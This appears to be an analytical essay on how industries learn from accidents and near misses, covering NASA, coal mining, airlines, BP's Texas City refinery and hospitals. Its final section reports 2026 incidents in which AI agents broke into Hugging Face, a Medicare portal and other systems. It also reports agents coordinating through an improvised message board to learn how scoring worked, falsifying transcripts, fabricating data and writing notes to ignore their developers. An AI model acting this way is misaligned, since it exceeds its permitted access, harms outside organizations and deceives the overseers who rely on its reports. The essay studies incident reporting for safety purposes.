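The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) found that foam had come off on over 80% of the 79 missions with usable photographs, although the original requirements did not allow debris to hit the Shuttle. Managers had come to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights. Investigators knew of six earlier flights on which foam had broken away from the same part of the tank, a ramp near the forward attachment. On the latest, in October 2002, a piece hit one of the boosters. NASA assigned engineers to study the problem and carried on launching.

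Six harmless events are very weak evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence they are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 39% per event. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board saw the same pattern as before Challenger and used Vaughan's work to explain it.

NASA fixed both faults only after they had killed people, redesigning the booster joint after Challenger and removing the foam ramp after Columbia. Madsen and Desai's findings would predict this pattern.

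### Experiments on judging near misses

Accident investigators already know which warning mattered, so they may overrate how clear it was. Experiments avoid this because researchers control what people know. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Some read that the mission succeeded. Others read that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the sun. A third group read that it was facing the wrong way and was lost.

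The manager's decisions were the same in every version. People rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the clean success, and much lower after the loss.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a forecast dust storm or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same estimate of the danger.

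Some extra confidence would be reasonable. If a 40% estimate of the risk of failure came from four failures in ten trials, three more trials without a failure should lower it to four in 13, or 31%. But if engineers know the risk well from other evidence, a few more trials without a failure should hardly change the estimate. Preferring to drive is therefore an error only to the extent that it goes beyond what the earlier storms justify.

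Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how it is described. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. This agrees with the airline study, in which airlines improved only after near misses with obvious danger.

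The researchers replicated the result with people of varying expertise, in scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. These replications came from the same team and used hypothetical choices. The airline study used real accidents, but Dillon and Tinsley also worked on it, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another scenario.

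## What made accident rates fall

Airlines, American reactors and American coal mines all became much safer, but accumulated experience does not explain well when they improved. Over four-fifths of the miner-years worked in American coal since 1900 came before 1969, yet the death rate fell fastest just after that. The risk of flying kept halving about every nine years even as growth in flights slowed. The main other explanations are better technology, stricter regulation and a changed mix of activity.

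### Technology, regulation and the mix of activity

An industry's average accident rate can fall because dangerous work shrinks as a share of the total, even if no job becomes safer. In coal mining, the shift to surface mining and the closure of small mines explain only a small part of the improvement in the 1970s. In aviation, progress can be hidden when riskier countries account for a growing share of boardings. The highest-risk group of countries accounted for about one in seven boardings in 2018–22. If that share doubled and every airline stayed as safe as before, the worldwide risk per boarding would rise by over 80%.

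American workplaces in general also became safer. Professional Safety's *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (2013) gives 17 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1971 and 13 in 1981, a fall of 24%. The death rate in coal mining fell by 71% between 1970 and 1980, so the general improvement can explain only a small part of the drop in coal mining.

New technology clearly mattered, but it is hard to separate from learning because engineers often designed it in response to accidents. For example, airliners carry terrain warnings because crews had flown into mountains. The benefit of technology also depends on how well people use it. Roof bolts spread through the coal mines in the 1950s, but deaths from roof falls fell sharply only after the 1969 Act. Regulation doesn't explain everything either, since coal mining kept getting safer after the 1980s without much more inspection.

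The best evidence for learning comes from airlines that operated under the same rules but had different accidents. Those whose accidents had more varied causes later had better safety records. The most likely account combines all of these explanations. Failures exposed problems, engineers and managers found remedies, and regulators or other companies pressed slower companies to adopt them. This process broke down in several industries, and comparing them gives some idea of what it requires.

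### Eight conditions

The table rates five cases on eight conditions. Coal appears twice because the 1969 Act changed some conditions but not others. The ratings are judgements based on each industry's history.

| Condition | US airlines | US nuclear plants | Coal to 1969 | Coal since 1970 | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and industry survive failures | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
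| Frequent precursors that resemble the disaster | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable designs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent investigators | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only after losses |
| Protected reporting and pooled data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Someone obliged to act | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Accidents costly to those in charge | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
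| Result | Risk fell steeply | Risk fell steeply until the 1990s | Death rate fell slowly | Death rate fell 71% in ten years | Two crews lost in 135 flights |

With eight conditions and only five cases, many combinations of conditions would fit the results equally well. The most useful comparisons are between cases that differ in only a few conditions.

The best of these comparisons is coal mining before and after the 1969 Act, and it suggests that an obligation to act is the most important condition. Roof bolts, safety rules and frequent roof falls all existed before the Act. The Act added a duty to follow an approved roof plan, and deaths from roof falls then dropped steeply. At Washington's DCA airport, controllers had identified the dangerous stretch of helicopter route, but no manager was required to move it or explain why not.

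The Act also made unsafe roofs more expensive, so we can't tell from coal mining whether the legal obligation or the higher cost reduced accidents. Before 1969, a roof fall that hit nobody cost an operator little. Insurers can charge owners for a danger before anyone is hurt, as they did by giving discounts for rock dusting and charging higher premiums to nuclear plants with poor grades.

Investigators need to be independent because the operator may be part of the problem. The NTSB can criticise the FAA, whereas NASA judged the shuttle's O-ring erosion and foam damage itself until outside boards investigated the deaths of two crews. Independent investigators may still lack the authority to require changes. The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In for years before the Washington collision, but it had not been made mandatory.

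The case for protected reporting and pooled data is weaker than commonly believed. Coal mining became safer in the 1970s without a comparable programme, and US airline risk fell steeply between 1998 and 2008, before airlines pooled near-miss data on a large scale. When people already know what causes deaths, they can make large safety gains without more reports. Reporting becomes more valuable when the remaining hazards are rare or unfamiliar. Airlines, for example, used pooled reports to reduce false terrain warnings.

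A count of warnings, such as close calls between taxiing aircraft at Atlanta and Memphis, means little without the number of operations. Analysts also have to look at the uneventful operations, which NASA's managers left out on the evening before Challenger's launch.

Airlines can keep flying after a crash and learn from the wreckage, but nuclear operators can't learn this way because one severe accident can close plants in other countries. American regulators instead study precursors, which are smaller events that could have led to a severe accident, and score each by how likely it was to do so. Precursors can replace accidents as a source of lessons only for hazards that produce them. A sea wall that is too low, for example, produces no precursors before a tsunami floods the plant.

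To lower accident rates, lessons from one machine must also apply to the next. Falcon 9 achieved its good record with a design that changed little, while American rockets as a group kept suffering design errors, probably because engineers kept changing the designs. Launch-weather rules did carry over, so a stable procedure can sometimes substitute for a stable design.

### Heinrich's ratio

Many safety managers assume that any small accident is a precursor of a large one. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In his 1931 book on industrial accidents, he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety manuals draw these numbers as a triangle, and many managers have concluded that reducing the accidents at the base will reduce major injuries in proportion.

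Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his original data are not available (Yorio and Moore, 2018, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*). According to *Professional Safety*, his later editions applied it only to accidents "of the same kind and involving the same person". Someone who slips on the same wet step 330 times may well break a hip once, but preventing those slips won't prevent an explosion.

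Minor injuries have fallen faster than serious ones. Between 1999 and 2003, the frequency of American workers' insurance claims fell by 34% for claims under $2,000, but by only 7% for claims over $50,000. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that over 15 years the rate of non-fatal injuries fell by 51% and the death rate by 25.5%. Some of the gap may come from under-reporting, because a company can hide a sprained wrist more easily than a death.

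The ASSP article also describes a study of injuries and near misses at seven multinational companies. The researchers judged that 21% of reported cases had killed or seriously injured someone, or could have done so if repeated. The share of minor injuries with this potential ranged from 10% to 36% between companies. A company that eliminated the other 79% of cases could report a much lower injury rate, but might not have prevented any deaths.

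The causes also differed. Failures in rules for lethal hazards, such as work at height, accounted for 42% of the potentially serious cases and none of the others. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers classed a case as potentially serious if the situation could kill, and companies write these rules for such situations. Even so, a back strain and a fall from a scaffold need different remedies.

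Yorio and Moore tested the safety triangle on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 by checking whether a mine with more nonfatal events in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. Taken separately, every type of event predicted deaths, partly because larger mines have more events of every type. After they accounted for hours worked and the other types of event, only two types still predicted deaths. Each permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a death by 37%, and each reported event without an injury raised them by 2%. Other injuries, whether or not the worker lost time, did not measurably raise the odds.

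Events in which nobody was hurt predicted deaths better than injuries did. The only injury-free events that mines have to report are dangerous ones, such as fires, explosions and roof falls, and about 75% of those in the study were falls of the roof or coal face. The reported events resembled the accidents that kill miners, unlike most sprains.

The study also found no fixed ratio. Because odds ratios multiply, the number of non-injury events that raise the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury is

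ln(6.63) / ln(1.08) ≈ 25

before the adjustment for hours and other events, and ln(1.37)/ln(1.02) ≈ 16 after it. Yorio and Moore give 83 for the unadjusted figure, which appears to come from dividing 6.63 by 0.08. They still conclude that reducing minor events should reduce deaths by some unknown amount. Their results support that much more strongly for roof falls than for minor injuries in general.

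### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a senior BP executive that its injury rate was the best ever. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how poorly that rate reflected the danger.

While restarting a distillation tower after maintenance, operators pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment.

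An injury rate mostly counts mishaps such as falls and cuts. BP's version also counted a death the same as any other injury, so the three deaths at the refinery in 2004 barely affected it. Leaks and other losses of containment, a more relevant measure, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded these but did not use them to manage the refinery. In 2003 it also dropped the completion of process safety work from its bonus formula, and the share completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

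Many closely similar events had preceded the accident. The liquid had risen beyond the gauge's range in over three-quarters of the tower's start-ups during the previous five years. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Three of these were missing from every BP database, and BP investigated at most two as safety incidents. Some staff were afraid to report problems. The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, concentrated on sites with high injury rates, so the low injury rate that reassured BP also made an inspection less likely.

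The year after the Texas City refinery explosion, senior BP executive John Mogford told a conference not to "get seduced by personal accident measures", according to the trade magazine ISHN. In Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*, the board lists improvements since the explosion, including better tracking of safety indicators and safer placement of trailers.

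One refinery's record is not enough to show that injury rates never predict explosions, and the seven-company study excluded explosions by design. But the Upper Big Branch mine disaster followed the same pattern. It happened the year after American coal mines had their fewest deaths on record.

### Hospital reporting

Hospitals have had far less trouble collecting reports. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) modelled its incident reporting partly on aviation's. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national system were patient falls (Macrae, 2015, *The problem with incident reporting*). Spending five minutes on each report would occupy about 85 people for a year. American nuclear plants, by contrast, filed 165 event reports in 2024.

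Macrae, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that hospitals copied aviation's collection of incident reports but not its investigation of them: "we collect too much and do too little". Airlines use reports, which are often brief and inaccurate, as prompts to investigate. The safety team that receives them is independent of the managers who run the flights, and those managers are accountable for the improvements that follow. Hospital staff often submit reports to their own supervisors, who may filter out bad news or use it to discipline people.

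Hospitals also use the number of reports to measure safety, although a rise may only mean that staff are more open, and a fall may mean that they have stopped noticing problems. According to Macrae, reports cover only a tiny fraction of the events that harm patients, so they can't show whether care has become safer.

Macrae's critics agree with some of this. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to his article, rejects the idea that more reports are always better, but the research group behind it had analysed over 50,000 primary care reports and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. Macrae accepts that some serious incidents have led to real improvements. Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *Patient safety's missing link*, also find that health systems have concentrated on reporting incidents at the expense of responding to them. Sehgal's later review calls the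 effect of reporting systems mixed.

This doesn't prove that hospital reporting has failed. A patient may die from illness, poor care or both, so a real improvement would be harder to detect than a fall in plane crashes. Macrae also advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended an independent national investigator for the NHS, so he had an interest in one of the remedies. Still, the hospital record fits the evidence from DCA, where the FAA had thousands of reports but nobody was responsible for adding up the dangerous ones.

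### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of learning can prevent every accident in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not expect and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow expected small failures in such systems to combine occasionally into accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

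Perrow also thought that no organization could manage both properties well. A tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time to improvise, but a complex system needs local judgement because headquarters can't anticipate every combination of faults. He placed nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions among the systems with both properties. He recommended abandoning nuclear power, but thought that society could tolerate and improve flying, where an accident kills fewer people.

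A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all complex and tightly coupled, and found organizations that ran them with very few serious failures. Leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly, and there were backups for people as well as equipment. Authority could also shift when necessary, so even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt landings on a carrier's flight deck, despite its strict hierarchy. Researchers call these high-reliability organizations.

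The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls in the archives, although this history had seemed to favour the high-reliability school because no weapon had gone off by accident and the military had every reason to be careful. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was miswired and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove towards the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

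Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. The faulty alarm was a safety device, so adding protection had created a new way to fail. He also found that commanders had reasons to play down such events, which limited what their organizations learned. A defender of high reliability theory could answer that the officer did stop the fighters, and that these organizations are good at catching errors before they do harm. The close calls support both readings, as did those involving taxiing aircraft at Atlanta.

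Taken literally, the claim that an accident must happen eventually is true of any activity with a steady risk. If accidents occur at a rate f per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−fT)

which approaches certainty as T grows, even for falls on a staircase. The more interesting version is that complex, tightly coupled systems have a minimum accident rate that better organization can't reduce. Airline flying is evidence against this, because Perrow counted aircraft among these systems and by 2022 their risk showed no sign of levelling off. Nuclear power has had too few accidents since 1990 to settle the question.

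High-reliability research studied organizations already known for good records, which is a weakness because a good record may not reflect a low accident rate. By the 3/n rule, thirty years without core damage at one reactor is consistent with a rate as high as one accident every ten years.

Many of the disasters in these industries were also more foreseeable than Perrow's theory suggests. Before Three Mile Island, Challenger, Columbia, Texas City and the Washington collision, the same kind of fault had appeared more than once or had nearly caused an accident.

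Managers can know the high-reliability ideas and still fail to act on them. In 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery used these ideas to analyse a furnace fire, and their team wrote that "bad news is not encouraged". That August, the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that major accidents were easy to ignore because they were rare. BP nevertheless told the refinery to cut its capital spending by another 25% for 2005.

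### Forgetting

Organizations can lose what they have learned, and the clearest measurements of this come from manufacturing. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimates that wartime shipyards lost about a quarter of their production knowledge each month, which would leave 3% after a year. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) estimates a loss of about 4% a month for Lockheed's TriStar airliner, which would leave 61%. Both studies measured the labour needed to build ships or aircraft, and their rates are too far apart to give a general figure. Safety lessons from a death in a coal mine seem to have lasted longer, but they too wore off within about five years.

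An industry that learns only from its accidents has a further problem. With x accidents a year and a share λ of knowledge surviving each year, as in the formula for launch organizations, the stock K settles where each year's lessons replace what the industry loses:

K = λK + x, so K = x / (1 − λ)

If an industry retains 90% of its accident experience from one year to the next (λ = 0.9), ten accidents a year sustain a stock of experience equal to 100 accidents, while one accident a year sustains a stock of only 10. As the industry gets safer, it has less experience to draw on, so the accident rate may stop falling or rise. Near misses can supply some of the missing lessons, and outside reviewers such as INPO can check that plants still apply the old ones.

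BP's Texas City refinery lost knowledge in several ways. Its central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. British investigators had examined a series of accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland and warned that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, but BP did not apply that lesson in Texas. In November 2004 Texas City's leaders showed supervisors photographs of the 23 workers who had died there in 30 years, but the plan that followed was mainly about getting workers to obey rules.

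Lessons last longer when engineers build them into equipment or regulators enforce them. A terrain warning system still works after everyone who remembers the crashes has retired. A company standard is easier to set aside. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery until it merged with BP, required its refineries to replace vent stacks of the kind involved in the explosion there with safer equipment, such as a flare, whenever they made major modifications. In 1997 it replaced the stack at Texas City with a similar one and did not connect it to a flare.

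## Frontier AI: the agent incidents of 2026 and how they were reported

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-documented accidents with these models involve agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps. Developers run very large numbers of agents while training and testing a model, usually in an isolated computer environment called a sandbox. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, entered other organizations' systems without permission. The companies have reported no deaths or injuries, so an industry that counts deaths would class these events as near misses. An accident investigator would still want to know who noticed each event, how soon they told anyone, and what they changed.

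### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents then made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

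OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. The clean-up at Hugging Face took two weeks, according to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, a Czech account of a lawsuit California later filed. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

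The attack did not improve the agents' test scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them, which it did not do. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

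OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but its own review makes the incident look less unusual. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated without authorization, and the training process rewarded some of the probing.

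### Three warnings in seven weeks

OpenAI staff saw the same kind of behaviour three times before the attack. The last column shows the number of days from each occasion to 11 July, when agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training | Leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of it | 46 |
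| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board in an ExploitGym test | Let the test continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents had crashed a shared software service and taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July | 6 |

The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the route that agents had been using, but agents found another and were back on the internet on 8 July. The responders had treated the outage as a security fault in one piece of software, and OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not yet understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. At DCA, too, the people who had seen the warning signs were separate from the people who could act on them.

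Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public notice that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming an attacker. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. OpenAI might have taken longer to link the agents to the theft if they had left its own systems alone, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found an OpenAI address in their records.

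### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

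OpenAI's response to the warnings was outside METR's scope. After the Washington collision, the NTSB spent much of its effort investigating why the FAA had not acted on what its staff knew. OpenAI is investigating the same question about itself, and its review was still under way when it published its report.

The evidence was also less reliable than flight recorder data. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although every case it saw was small. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to other AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

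### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent's task was to research spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It retrieved non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

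Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and texts that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

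TechRadar gives both July and mid-August as the time of discovery. If July is correct, OpenAI waited at least 41 days to tell anyone.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to establish more facts first. He now thinks "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents.

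### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package published by one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Models from Google and Meta were also involved in incidents at Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models.

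Outsiders discovered another OpenAI case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had known about the episode but had not disclosed it.

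*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In one, a model that could not find the earnings data it needed made some up. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. An unreleased model wrote itself notes that included directions to ignore its developers' messages.

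The incident disclosed on 18 November caused no harm outside the company. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI thinks the cause may be training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

### From event to disclosure

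| Incident | First event | Developer found it | Developer disclosed it | First event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet during OpenAI training | 26 May | About 26 May | August | Over two months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | 83 days |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April | By July | 30 July | Three to four months |
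| OpenAI models upload files to public websites | October 2025 | By September 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |

The quickest disclosure was of the one incident that the victim had already made public. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and then at least another 29 to report it. Better monitoring would shorten only the first delay.

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a similar pace of disclosure across the industry. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version.

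The true median is probably longer. An incident from August 2026 could enter the ledger only if its developer disclosed it within a few months, so the slowest disclosures from recent months are missing. Incidents that nobody discloses are also missing.

### Pauses and changes in practice

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work on the family of models behind the attack and locked away their weights, the files that contain a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

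OpenAI then slowed the development of other models. The AI newsletter thezvi reports that the company paused training of Astra, its next flagship model, for two weeks while a larger training run stayed on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed this to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. OpenAI says the larger run restarted on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities.

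A second pause came in late September (Parekh, 2026, *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*). It covered training, testing and most tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests.

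Anthropic halted its external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In each case, the developer itself decided when to stop and when the new safeguards were good enough to restart.

Other changes may last longer. OpenAI's response plan will now specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run. The on-call team made that decision on 27 June without such criteria. The company told the Australian inquiry that it had raised the share of its computing power spent on aligning models with their intended goals to a "low double-digit percentage".

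The incidents have also affected companies that had none of their own. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks set up teams to study what had happened. The banks have since limited their own agents' access and running time, and have prepared backup plans in case they must shut an agent down.

### Counts without exposure

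Published counts of agent incidents differ enormously. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers working through tens of thousands of cases, while California's lawsuit cites at least 80 and Manifold's ledger lists 59. Each count has its own threshold for inclusion. The tallies of air accidents for 2025 also use different thresholds, but they come with the number of flights. No AI developer appears to publish incidents per agent-hour or by any other measure of exposure.

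The Hugging Face test comes closest to being an exception. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were roughly 1% to 6% of them. That figure describes one test, in which some safeguards were off and a large share of the tasks were unsolved. OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold, but its summary of the result omitted the underlying rates. It also charted rates of misbehaviour within one training run, which can show a trend during that run but not how often incidents happen across the company.

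If "billions" of past runs means two billion, and OpenAI notified 100 organizations, it notified one organization for every 20 million runs. This rough company-wide rate is nearly useless because some runs last seconds and others days, the search was unfinished, and 700 agents contributed to a single break-in. OpenAI should be able to calculate a much better rate, because it is searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of over $500,000 a day, that would show how long each agent ran.

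### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report incidents. The table adds OpenAI's voluntary procedure.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Who sees the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials, with anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
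| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the state | 72 hours | State officials | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developer to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Those authorities | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| OpenAI's procedure | Staff to the company's safety teams, then the company to the public | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | Everyone | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

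SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "critical safety incidents". Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case might qualify, since ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, but a lawyer could argue that they showed no added risk of catastrophe. The Medicare break-in probably falls outside the law.

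California forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules do not give a developer that reports its own mistake the kind of protection that ASRS gives a pilot.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, showing that disclosing incidents can expose a company to legal action. According to Inc. Russia, the suit accuses the company of unfair competition and of endangering the public, and asks the court to order changes to its testing. The 80 or more incidents it cites come at least partly from OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and objects that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every large developer has.

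New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigates slowly therefore has more time to report, so the difference between New York's deadline and California's could be smaller than it looks.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates until the incident is resolved, followed by a final report. EU law also protects employees who report breaches of the Act.

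The Hugging Face attack seems to fall under the five-day reporting deadline, but the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was an internal prototype. The wiki posts are even harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that they fit neither the code's category of security breaches nor its categories of serious harm.

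OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, describes how the company plans to meet the Californian and European rules. Its agents had first reached the internet during training two days earlier. The framework includes loss of control among the risks whose likelihood and severity the company estimates.

OpenAI's later procedure is broader than any of the laws, because staff can flag an incident even if it did no harm and its significance is uncertain. If others reject an employee's suggestion to disclose a case, the employee can appeal to senior leaders. Cases become public within six business days if they need no further investigation, and within 12 if they need a minor one. Complex cases involving other organizations generally go on a slower track with no fixed deadline. The Medicare break-in would probably have gone on that track, even though someone outside the company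 needed to know about it quickly.

### Sharing between companies and governments

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Participation is voluntary, there is no reporting deadline and the public doesn't see what members share. The arrangement resembles ASIAS in these ways, but ASIAS also has the FAA as a partner.

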